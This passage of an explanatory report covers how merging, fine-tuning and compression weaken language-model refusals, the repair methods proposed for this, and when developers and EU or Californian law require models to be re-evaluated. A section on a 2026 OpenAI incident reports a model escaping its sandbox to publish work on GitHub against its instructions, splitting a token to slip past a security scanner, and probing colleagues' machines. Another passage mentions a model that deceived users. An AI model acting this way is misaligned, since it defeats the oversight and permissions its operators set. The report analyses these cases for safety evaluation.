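Parents that share a recent ancestor are less likely to cause this problem. For example, with weights of (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), both parents have a product of 0.99 and the midpoint has a product of 1. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, note that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint often lie in a connected region where the error stays low, which helps explain why merging works. But researchers usually identify such regions by task performance, so a merged model could stay in one and still stop refusing harmful requests.

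### One bad parent

Merging in a misaligned model can make the result unsafe, according to Zhe and colleagues' description of an early paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024). *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) attributes a stronger finding to the same paper, that merges can be highly misaligned even when every parent is safe. The midpoint example shows that this is possible in principle.

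Zhe and colleagues' own baseline is much more reassuring. They fine-tuned each of six chat models separately on five harmless datasets covering everyday instructions, mathematics and code, then merged every pair of the five resulting models, which gave ten merges per chat model. For each of the six chat models, the merges' average attack success rate on plainly worded harmful requests was 0.0%. Merging alone therefore did not make the models answer ordinary harmful requests, although specially written prompts could still get past their refusals.

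The parents probably explain much of the difference. Zhe and colleagues mainly used a method that adds each parent's changes to the model they all came from:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha_1 \Delta_1 + \alpha_2 \Delta_2$$

Here θ₀ is the original chat model, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes made by fine-tuning, and the αs set how much of each change to include. In these experiments, θ₀ and the fine-tuned models all refused harmful requests. If both αs are ½, the merge includes only half of each change and stays fairly close to a safe model. If fine-tuning had removed one model's refusals, half of that change would remain in the merge and might be enough to cause harm.

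Comparing the two studies can't settle this, because they also differ in their models and tests. A better experiment would repeat a merge with the same settings but replace one safe parent with an unsafe one. The safe result also covers only parents derived from the same chat model. A hobbyist who merges two downloaded models may know that they have the same architecture but know little about how their makers trained them.

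Roy and colleagues propose a merging method that protects safety directly. It estimates which directions in the weights matter for safety and penalises movement along them. Suppose a task model differs from the safe model by 1 in each of two directions, and the first is sensitive and the second is not. A simplified version of the method chooses the merged model's movement (d₁, d₂) to minimise

$$9(d_1 - 1)^2 + (d_2 - 1)^2 + 9\mu d_1^2$$

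The first two terms keep the merge close to the task model, and the last penalises movement in the sensitive direction. With μ = 3, the best choice is d₁ = 0.25 and d₂ = 1, so the merge keeps a quarter of the risky change and all of the harmless one.

The full method also adds a penalty if an overall measure of alignment falls below a chosen level. Roy and colleagues report better safety than earlier merging methods on five model families, with no loss of usefulness. But a penalty discourages unsafe merges without ruling them out. The method also has to identify the sensitive directions correctly, and Springer and colleagues' work on fine-tuning suggests this may be difficult.

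### Merging with a public base model

Although a base model hasn't been trained to do harm, it is an unsafe parent for a merge because it hasn't been trained to refuse either. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* measured the effect of merging a chat model with its own base to make it more accurate and less overconfident. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are safer, the Gemma 3 12B chat model scored 86.4 and its base 43.2. A merge with only 10% base weights scored 58.2, well below the score of about 82 expected if safety fell in proportion to the base's share.

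The paper's results don't quite support its conclusion that such merges add no new risk. It reasons that anyone can already download the base model and that, on the argument mentioned earlier, a merge is never less safe than the base. On ToxiGen, the Qwen2.5 7B base scored 60.3 and the chat model 82.8, but all nine merges scored below both, between 57.8 and 59.3. On a test of hazardous knowledge, where higher scores are more dangerous, all nine Gemma merges scored slightly higher than either parent. These gaps are small and may be partly due to chance, but they show that the paper hasn't established its general rule.

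More seriously, the argument ignores how useful the merge is. The Gemma base followed 19% of instructions in a standard test, and the chat model followed 77%. With the paper's main merging method, the merge with 10% base weights followed 76%. It followed instructions almost as well as the chat model but had lost about two-thirds of the chat model's advantage on the toxicity test. Neither parent had that combination. A criminal might be able to produce something similar by fine-tuning the chat model, but that is a different argument, which depends on how easy the fine-tuning would be.

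The public base model is also the wrong comparison for most users. If the bank replaced its chat model with such a merge, its customers would get a less safe assistant than before, even though the merge is safer than the base model, which they had never used.

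## Whether alignment work can be divided by training stage

Like banks and hobbyists, teams inside a large developer may change a model that someone else has made safe. Several teams may work on the same model in turn. One filters the pretraining data, another runs preference training, a third runs reinforcement learning, and a fourth builds the filters and monitoring for deployment. Each team solves its own safety problem, and the company expects the combined work to make the model safe.

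If alignment work could be divided by training stage, an evaluator could certify each stage separately and combine the certificates. A developer could also replace one stage without reassessing the others.

### When the results add up

Engineers often combine parts by giving each one an assumption and a guarantee. Suppose stage i of training turns the weights θᵢ₋₁ into θᵢ. The team responsible promises that if the incoming model meets an assumption Aᵢ, the outgoing model will meet a guarantee Gᵢ. For the final model to meet every guarantee, the earlier guarantees must ensure that Aᵢ is true when stage i begins, and stage i must preserve them:

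$$G_j(\theta_{i-1}) \Rightarrow G_j(\theta_i) \quad \text{for every } j < i$$

Either requirement can fail. Suppose the deployment team builds an output filter for a model that answers in plain English. If reinforcement learning later teaches the model to write most of its answers in computer code, the filter may miss harmful ones, even though the filter itself has not changed.

Preserving other teams' results is harder because a team usually knows its own target better than theirs. A data-filtering team might guarantee that the pretraining data contained nothing about making pathogens, and no later stage can make that false. But people care whether the model knows how to make pathogens, and it could learn that from documents used in a later stage.

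Requiring every stage to preserve safety perfectly would be too strict, so a developer could set a budget instead. If stage j leaves the unsafe rate at no more than δⱼ, and each later stage i raises it by at most εᵢⱼ, then after n stages

$$R_j(\theta_n) \le \delta_j + \sum_{i>j} \varepsilon_{ij}$$

A model that starts at 3% and goes through stages that add at most 1, 0.5 and 2 percentage points could end as high as 6.5%. This limit holds only if each stage's ε applies to every model the stage might receive. That is hard to establish, because evidence on fine-tuning and compression shows that the same procedure can barely affect one model and badly damage another.

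### A target met and a guarantee broken

Suppose a simple model decides whether to answer a request from two facts about it. Let h be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let k be 1 if it concerns the bank's products and 0 otherwise. The model answers if the score

$$s = b + wk - vh$$

is above zero. The safety team sets b = 1, w = 0 and v = 2. Harmless requests then score 1 and harmful ones score −1, so the model refuses exactly the harmful requests.

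A second team wants the model to be more confident about the bank's products and aims for a score of 4 on questions about them. It trains the model on harmless product questions, for which the score is b + w. Both weights affect this score equally, so training raises each by 1.5, which brings the score to 4.

A harmful request unrelated to the bank now scores 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and a question about laundering money through one of the bank's savings accounts scores 4 − 2 = 2, so the model answers both. The second team won't notice this if it tests only harmless product questions.

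The only weight that responds to harm, v, hasn't changed, so freezing it would have made no difference. The two targets are compatible, because the model would meet both if v were 5. But the safety team had finished its work, and the second team didn't know that v needed to rise.

Olmo 3 may be a mild real example. The developer's own safety score for the model rose slightly during preference training, but the model also fulfilled more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, as scored by that benchmark's judge.

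### How the car industry certifies parts

The flat electric motor described earlier was a safety element out of context, a component that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers such components in Part 10, *Road vehicles*. Part 10 is guidance, and the other parts of the standard take precedence if they disagree with it.

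ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, explains how this works for software. The supplier makes assumptions about the safety requirements the part will have to meet and the conditions it will run under, builds a safety case on those assumptions, and lists them in a safety manual. The conditions the customer must satisfy are called assumptions of use, and the supplier's claims hold only if all applicable ones are met.

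The integrator, the company that puts the part into a vehicle, must check that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that the assumptions of use hold. If either check fails, it must add other safety measures or choose a different part. It must also follow the safety manual and justify any departure from it. Among chip makers, Microchip requires integrators to fulfil every assumption of use listed in its manual, and Renesas describes starting an impact analysis when an assumption doesn't fit a new setting.

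ZVEI illustrates the need for these checks with a steering lock that must never engage while the car is moving. The lock's software gets the car's speed from another control unit. If the reported speed is wrongly zero, the lock could engage on a motorway even though its own software is working as designed. The engineers therefore check that the speed message is intact and require the speed signal itself to meet the strictest safety level.

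### A safety manual for a model

In the bank's case, the developer would be the supplier and the bank the integrator. A safety manual for a chat model might contain assumptions like these:

| Assumption of use | How the bank could check it |
|---|---|
| The product is a text chat in English, with no access to software tools | Inspect the product |
| The prompt format, temperature and reasoning mode match those used in testing | Read the settings |
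| A filter screens questions and answers | Test the filter |
| The weights are unchanged | Compare hashes |
| Customers' requests resemble the test requests | Sample conversations, which gives a partial answer |
| Any further training leaves refusals intact | Test the new model |

The first four assumptions are much like a chip maker's, and a developer could publish them today. But the fourth stops being true as soon as the bank fine-tunes the model. Car makers don't make comparable changes to a microcontroller after buying it, and ZVEI describes typical safety elements out of context as parts that companies can reuse "without modification".

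To allow fine-tuning, the developer would have to rely on the last assumption instead. The bank has to test the finished model to check that assumption. Searching its records for harmful material isn't enough, because training on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. The certificate for the original part therefore saves the bank very little work in this case.

Unneeded functions are another difficulty. A general-purpose car part often includes functions the integrator doesn't need, and ZVEI says the integrator has to make sure they stay inactive, for example by checking that the rest of the software never calls them. The bank doesn't need its chatbot to know chemistry, but a language model has no list of separate functions to switch off. The bank could tell the model to discuss only banking and add a filter to block other subjects, though customers might find ways around both.

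### Constraining the later stages

One remedy is to make each later training stage preserve what earlier stages established. Certified regions of weights provably do this, but so far only for small networks and single layers. Methods for chat models have no such proof, so they must be judged by their test results.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on five versions of the Alpaca dataset, one without added harmful examples and four in which such examples made up 5% to 20% of the data. Without protection, the average harmful score was 37.34%. Lisa, which tries to maintain safety during fine-tuning, reduced it to 14.57% with almost no loss of accuracy. SafeLoRA, which removes the parts of an update that seem to threaten safety, reduced it only to 30.46%.

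Almost all of this harm came from the versions with deliberately harmful examples. On the version without them, the unprotected model scored 3.07%, so the bank would have gained little from either method if its records had a similar effect.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *TRACE*. They imagined a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, some of whom supply harmful data on purpose. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The customer trained the model on 1,000 harmful examples in the first test, and on 500 harmful examples mixed with maths problems in the second.

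| Method | Safe answers after harmful data | Safe answers after mixed data | Maths accuracy after mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11% | 12% | 40% |
| SPF (constrains fine-tuning) | 10% | 15% | 29% |
| SafeLoRA (trims the update) | 23% | 92% | 33% |
| SafeDelta (trims the update) | 15% | 98% | 2% |
| OneShot (brief safety training afterwards) | 13% | 33% | 40% |
| EnchTable (adds a safety patch) | 10% | 22% | 43% |
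| TRACE (adds a safety patch) | 100% | 100% | 40% |

SPF barely improved safety and made the model worse at maths. SafeDelta has an excellent score in the middle column, but along with the harm it removed almost everything the model had learned about maths. Safety and usefulness therefore have to be measured on the same model. Li and colleagues were comparing other teams' methods with their own, and the other methods might do better in an independent test.

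### Restoring safety at the end

A second remedy is to let later stages do some damage and then repair it before release. Tan and colleagues' method, Q-realign, makes the repair during quantization, a compression step that many companies already perform. In the original chat model, harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different patterns of activity, and fine-tuning blurs the difference. Q-realign tries to restore it by choosing how to scale and clip values as it compresses the model to 8 bits.

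First, the team trains a simple linear classifier for each layer of the original model to tell the two kinds of request apart. When it compresses the fine-tuned model, it keeps the activity for harmless requests as close as possible to what it was. For harmful requests, it minimises

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(w \cdot \hat h + b)}\right)$$

Here ĥ is the compressed layer's activity, w and b are the classifier's weights and bias, and the score w·ĥ + b is positive when the classifier classifies a request as harmful. The penalty is 0.69 at a score of 0 and falls to 0.05 at a score of 3. Compression with this penalty therefore moves the layer's activity on harmful requests back to where the original model would have recognised them as harmful.

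Across the five versions of Alpaca, Q-realign reduced the average harmful score from 37.34% to 7.64%, while average accuracy fell from 47.88% to 47.19%. The best existing method in the comparison left the harmful score at 12.73%. Repairing a model with seven billion weights took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The bank could fit this into its routine, though Tan and colleagues tested no model with more than nine billion weights.

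TRACE adds a small adapter, called a safety patch, to the fine-tuned weights. To train the patch, TRACE gradually corrupts a copy of the base model by training it on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. After each step, it freezes the copy and trains the patch to restore refusals without making ordinary answers worse. The patch therefore has to work on many versions of the model, from slightly to badly damaged. Training the patch takes about 21 minutes, and adding it to a customer's model takes less than half a second.

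In the six main tests with purely harmful data, which used a Llama model and a Qwen model, TRACE raised the share of safe answers to 100%. When customers trained for longer on such data, the lowest share was 98.7%. With mixed data, the share was at least 94%. Accuracy on the customers' tasks stayed within 1.7 points of the unprotected models.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. A patch trained only on the final, most corrupted copy produced 9.0% safe answers, slightly worse than no patch at all. Patches trained without ordinary examples in either half of the process made the model repeat the same few tokens and score about as well as guessing on general knowledge. The judge classed at least 94% of these models' answers as unsafe, which was probably a mistake, since repeated tokens contain no harmful information.

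The choice of judge also greatly affected how bad the original damage looked. The main judges rated no more than 10% of the unprotected models' answers as safe after fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, while another judge, which checked for refusals, found them in 58% of cases. Both measurements showed that TRACE helped.

TRACE also assumes that the developer keeps the weights and the patch private. Anyone with both could subtract the patch in less than a second and recover the harmful model. TRACE is therefore a remedy for closed models that a developer fine-tunes for its customers.

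### Safety as a portable part

TRACE's patch works on many models built from the same base model. Other researchers have also tried to make safety a separate component that developers can build once and add wherever they need it.

*ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a safe model to be harmful, treated the difference between the two models as a "safety vector", and added a scaled version of this vector to a specialised model. The method was tested on Llama 3 models for code, maths and medicine that other people had published, which is closer to real use than testing on models fine-tuned for an experiment. Unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 4.6% for code, from 47.1% to 1.8% for maths and from 8.3% to 0.9% for medicine. The models lost at most about three points of accuracy.

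Results elsewhere were less impressive. A specialised Mistral model still gave unsafe answers to 15.0% of harmful requests, down from 64.8%. In tests by Li and colleagues, as few as 4% of the answers from fine-tuned models with EnchTable were safe. Two of the TRACE researchers had also worked on EnchTable, so they probably knew how to use it properly. The most likely explanation for the low figure is that the customers in these tests trained on deliberately harmful data, whereas Wu and colleagues mostly repaired models that were meant to do a particular job well.

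Adding more of the safety vector doesn't always help either. In the code model, the unsafe rate fell as Wu and colleagues raised the vector's strength to about 0.12, but began to rise at higher strengths.

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) train an adapter that makes a deliberately weakened model behave like the safe original, and keep it only in the layers that respond most to harmful requests. To fit the adapter to a new model, they use a few safety examples to adjust one number per layer, which sets the adapter's strength in that layer. They make one adapter for each of five base models and reuse it on four versions of that model, each fine-tuned for a different task, such as sorting news articles.

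Fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.21% to 39.91%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.44%. Average task accuracy barely changed, from 90.06% before to 90.12% after. A gain of almost six points on one task offset small losses elsewhere, but without it the average would have fallen by only a quarter of a point. The safety benefit varied more between base models. SafeGene cut the attack success rate by 21.5 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by only 4.4 points for Llama 3 8B.

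An attack success rate of 28% would be alarming in a bank's chatbot, but the measured rate depends heavily on the judge. For the larger Qwen2.5 model, the main judge put the rate after fine-tuning at 42.9%. A second judge, given a sample of 2,400 answers, found 80 successful attacks, or 3.3%. SafeGene returned the model roughly to its original level of safety according to the first judge, but made it about five times as safe as the original according to the second. The evidence that SafeGene helps is fairly good, but an evaluator couldn't use it to certify a particular rate.

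These methods all produce a component to add after a model's safety has been damaged. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead try to give a model safety that will survive later training. They start with SafeLM, a small model whose developers rewrote unsafe web pages before pretraining. Its refusals hold up well under fine-tuning, but it has little general ability. The researchers use SafeLM to train an ordinary model of the same size, which writes its own answers and learns to match SafeLM's next-token probabilities at each position.

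They then fine-tuned several models on maths problems and compared attack success rates:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student taught on the teacher's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student taught on its own answers | 0.16% | 5.16% |

The last two student models looked almost equally safe before fine-tuning, but afterward one was three times as vulnerable as the other. A team that received either model with its earlier test results would have had no warning of this.

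The student taught on its own answers also kept its general ability, averaging 48.2% on four tests, compared with the teacher's 27.4%. But the protection weakened when the student came from a different family. After fine-tuning, attacks on a Llama model with eight billion weights succeeded 11.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% with ordinary safety training. The advantage disappeared when a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The researchers had only one teacher, and they haven't tested whether the protection survives merging or quantization.

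### Refusals, goals and honesty

Most of these tests measure whether a model refuses obviously harmful requests. Such requests are easy to collect, so they are a sensible place to start, but refusing them is only part of what developers mean by alignment. A model could deceive its users and exceed its authority, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, while refusing every obviously harmful request.

Restoring refusals may also leave other damage in place, because a safety patch adds to the customer's update without removing it. After a repair like TRACE, a model corrupted by training on insecure code might refuse to explain how to make a weapon and still give a customer ruinous financial advice. A developer would have to test for such damage directly, before and after the repair, for instance by giving the model a task it can't complete and checking whether it admits failing.

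Even refusals need a more precise test than these benchmarks provide. Li and colleagues trained their patch to answer every harmful request with the same one-sentence apology. They did not test ambiguous requests, and they leave excessive refusal to future work. A customer who asks the bank how card fraud works, perhaps after losing money to it, might get the same apology as someone planning fraud.

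A repair is also another stage, which depends on its own assumptions and can undo earlier work. Q-realign relies on classifiers trained on the original model, and SafeGene needs a compatible architecture. If the bank repairs its model and retrains it the following month, it has to check whether the repair still works. Wang and colleagues warn against treating SafeGene as a complete guarantee and recommend combining it with human evaluation and monitoring.

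Developers can still divide alignment work between teams, as long as each team hands over its tests along with the model. In the example with three weights, the second team would have found the problem if it had rerun the first team's test on harmful requests. On present evidence, no team can certify its own stage and assume the guarantee will hold in the finished model.

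## When to evaluate, and who must evaluate again

Even if every team hands over its tests along with the model, someone has to decide when to run them and who pays for them. A developer can test a model during training, before its own employees use it, and before release. After release, someone can test it again after each change.

### Four chances to catch a problem

Testing during training lets a developer stop a bad run before spending the rest of the training budget, and while few people have access to the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of twelve companies, notes that even an unreleased model is a risk if it is hazardous and the company can't protect the weights from theft. But early results soon go out of date. Olmo 3's unsafe rate changed from one stage to the next, so a developer that tests every stage gets many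 results that don't describe the model it releases. A quick initial check can reduce the amount of testing. Microsoft, for instance, looks for signs of advanced ability during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and investigates further only if it finds them.

The next chance to evaluate comes before the model gets access to the company's code, passwords and computers. Employees may give a new model more freedom than any customer would, so a fault that is harmless in a chat window can do real damage once the model has this access. The main drawback is that researchers, who want the newest model for their own work, have to wait for it.

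A test before release can cover the weights, settings and filters that the public will use. For an open-weight model, it is also the last test whose result the developer can fully act on. But the pressure to pass is greatest then, because the company has already paid for the model and may have promised it to customers.

Only a test after modification measures the bank's version directly. It can show whether fine-tuning or compression has made the model answer requests it used to refuse. The total work of testing grows with the number of derivatives, though, and it falls on people who know less about the model than its developer does.

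The length of a test matters as well as its timing. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong about once in every 200 hours of work. A hundred test runs of ten minutes each add up to about 17 hours and have an 8% chance of catching the failure. If fifty employees each run the model for eight hours, the failure has an 86% chance of happening on the first day. These figures assume that the failure is equally likely at any moment. If it appears only after the model has spent an hour on one problem, ten-minute runs will never catch it, however many the developer does.

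### A failure that took an hour

Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods and had used it to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. It then allowed limited internal use under monitoring. In July, OpenAI described two kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

One incident occurred while staff were measuring the model's research ability on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked entrants to submit their work on the public website GitHub. It was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access, and it spent an hour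 finding a weakness in the sandbox before uploading the work. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This did little harm, but the company could not recall the idea, just as it could not recall published weights. The episode also shows that an evaluation can cause a leak if the model can reach the outside world.

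In the other case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions. A security scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote in its comments to the user that it did this to get around the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action at a time could accept each of these steps.

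OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new evaluations. Models that improved on these also behaved more safely in later use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, after finding that its models tended to lose track of them.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The user then decides whether the model may continue.
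- It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

The system that employees got back therefore had different weights and different safeguards. Neither a certificate for the original checkpoint nor an assessment of the original safeguards would have covered it.

To check the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity, which is debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, the model had no good reason to connect to other machines assigned to the same employee or to try to get into colleagues' machines, but it did both.

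A replay is also a limited test. OpenAI gives no figures for it, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing the second time. More importantly, the replay used situations OpenAI already knew about, so it could show that the safeguards would have helped with those failures, but not how they would handle new ones. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

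OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should expand access in stages. The case supports this fairly well, because employees found failures that tests had missed while OpenAI could still withdraw the model. But staged access makes a developer's own staff, and sometimes outsiders' systems, part of the test. It also depends on the model being contained at the start. The attack on Hugging Face happened during development, so even a check before employee use can come too late.

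### What makes developers test again

Companies cannot repeat their full set of tests after every small update, so their policies have to say which changes require a new evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets the main legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover similar topics. The main triggers for a new evaluation in these documents are as follows.

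| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that triggers a new analysis | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks | Release of a model significantly more capable than any already analysed | A new version with new abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks |
| Regular review | Every six months, for the most capable models | Every three to six months, for all released models | Periodic, for models that might evade oversight |
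| Models in internal use | Covered in some cases, for risks from evading oversight | Analysis due within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Review before high-risk internal use, for models above certain capability levels |

OpenAI gives three examples of changes that could require an updated report: further training that materially alters the model's capabilities, a new use or connection that makes the model riskier, and a serious incident. The long-running model's failures would fit the third example if OpenAI counted them as serious. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, though it doesn't promise to.

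The six-month review has exceptions. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception saves work on a report that would soon be obsolete, but a planned release may not happen, as was the case with GPT-6.1 Astra.

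Anthropic replaced its earlier rule in February 2026. The version METR quotes required a full assessment when a model had used at least four times as much "effective compute" (a measure that also counts improvements in training methods) as the last fully assessed model. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered one. Anthropic set a time limit because it had no better way to estimate how much those improvements added. The company now publishes a Risk Report covering all its released models, and adds a separate analysis when a new model is much more capable or an internal one is much riskier.

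If reviews happen every six months, a fault that enters at a random moment goes unreviewed for three months on average. Anthropic's 30-day limit for internal models is shorter, but it starts when the company recognises the risk, and employees are already using the model by then. The limit is a deadline for publication, so the company may have done the analysis earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on a review process before internal deployment.

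Google DeepMind has the most detailed rule for successive versions. After each post-training run, it compares checkpoints with the last one that received a full assessment, using factors such as size, origin and benchmark scores. If the difference looks important, the company may run a short version of its tests for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to repeat the full assessment. Comparing with the last fully assessed checkpoint, and not just the previous version, guards against the gradual drift described earlier.

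### Gaining abilities and losing refusals

Most of these triggers depend on a model becoming more capable, as do those in several other policies in METR's comparison. Amazon re-evaluates before major updates that could meaningfully improve a model's abilities, and the South Korean company Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. But the most common damage from fine-tuning and compression is that the model refuses fewer harmful requests, often without becoming more capable. Google DeepMind's rule wouldn't require another full capability assessment for a compressed version that had stopped refusing harmful requests but had no new abilities. Other parts of the policy, such as monitoring after release, might still reveal the problem.

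OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model below the High level, unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly.

OpenAI's exemption makes sense for severe harms. A model below High is acceptable because it doesn't know enough to give significant help with a biological weapon, whether or not it refuses, and compression is unlikely to add that knowledge. This reasoning fails once a model passes the threshold, because its safety then depends partly on refusals and filters, so OpenAI is right to end the exemption there. The reasoning also fails for lesser harms, such as help with a scam, which models well below High can already provide.

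The trigger for re-evaluation has to match the reason for considering the model safe. If the model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer can wait for signs of greater ability before testing again. If safety depends on the model refusing requests, any change to the weights could make a new test necessary. If it depends on a filter, the developer should retest when the filter changes or when the model starts writing kinds of answers the filter has not handled before.

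### When the law assigns a new provider

These policies apply to the companies that wrote them. The bank has no such policy, so whether it must test its version depends on the law.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed the model and put it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. They generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Many models small enough to run on a laptop exceed that figure.

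If the original provider keeps training a model after the main pretraining run, the result is legally still the same model, even if the provider has already released it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that this includes fine-tuning for a specialised purpose and fine-tuning that someone else does on the provider's behalf. Legally, a model is therefore closer to a pipeline than to a checkpoint. Changing the weights doesn't automatically create a new set of duties, and the provider can't escape its existing ones by also renaming the model.

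A different rule applies to outsiders like the bank. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission assumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third as much training compute as the original model did.

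Even then, its duties are limited to the modification. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists technical documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy, none of which requires repeating a safety test. If the model poses systemic risk, however, the new provider must meet all the obligations that come with that status and notify the Commission.

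Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice accept more demanding duties for models with systemic risk. According to the passages METR quotes, they must assess risks throughout the model's life, run lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, and complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. They must repeat the full assessment if something materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI's triggers follow this wording closely.

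California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". They must also send a state agency summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose.

This provision gives no figure for how much modification is substantial. One interpretation, from Google DeepMind's policy, is that a new version must have greater capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Since SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, a company's own definition can have legal consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which may help explain why capability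 is so prominent in the law, as it is in the policies.

### A hundred million times below the threshold

The EU's compute criterion is precise enough to check. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so a model with eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

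operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. To reach it, the bank would have to train the model on another five trillion tokens, or ten billion customer records of 500 tokens each.

The next table compares this threshold with changes like those in earlier sections, all applied to the same model.

| Modification | Training operations | Fraction of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 100 examples of 500 tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 100 million |
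| One pass over 5,000 such examples | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 2 million |
| Training on 300 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | About 1 in 17,000 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | None | Zero |
| Averaging the weights with another model's | None | Zero |

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, training on one hundred harmless examples removed most of a Llama model's refusals. A hundred passes of such training would use only a millionth of the compute that would make the bank a provider. Rounding and merging don't count toward that threshold at all, although both can change safety considerably.

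A company that doesn't know how much compute the original model used, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. According to Freshfields, this is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 14 million times the compute the 100 examples need.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold is deliberately high because the Commission wants to balance innovation and regulation, and doesn't think every fine-tuned version should count as a new model. It expects most fine-tuning and minor modifications to fall below the threshold, and presents the limits on the new provider's duties as another way to support innovation. Without such a rule, a student who adapted a model over a weekend might have to complete the same paperwork as the company that trained it.

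The criterion has other advantages. A company can calculate its compute before training starts, and two people who calculate it will get about the same answer. They might disagree about whether the model had become less safe, since that depends on the test requests and the judge. Compute is also a reasonable guide to new abilities, because making a model much more capable in general usually takes a lot of training.

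The compute threshold is a very poor guide to whether a model has lost its refusals. This matters most for an open model with systemic risk, if part of the reason for accepting the risk is that the model refuses dangerous requests. Someone could remove those refusals, and greatly increase the risk, with almost no compute and far less than the threshold. That person would not become a provider by making the change, even though the original provider had no part in it.

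Several companies modifying a model in turn could also change it substantially without any of them crossing the threshold. If three companies each added a quarter of the original training compute and counted only their own contribution, the final model would have had 75% more training compute than the original. Google DeepMind's rule guards against this kind of cumulative change, but only in its own models.

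Conversely, a company that further trained an existing model on five trillion tokens of harmless text in another language would become a provider even if the model remained as safe as before. This is less of a problem, because the extra documentation would cost little compared with the training.

The Commission's criterion is therefore reasonable for deciding who should document a new model, but not for deciding when someone needs to check refusals again. A regulator could treat these as separate duties. A basic test of refusals takes little computing. Suppose the bank gives its model the 1,840 harmful requests that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, and the answers average 500 tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the answers need about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is about six times as much as one pass over the 100 examples, but one modern graphics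 processor could do it in minutes.

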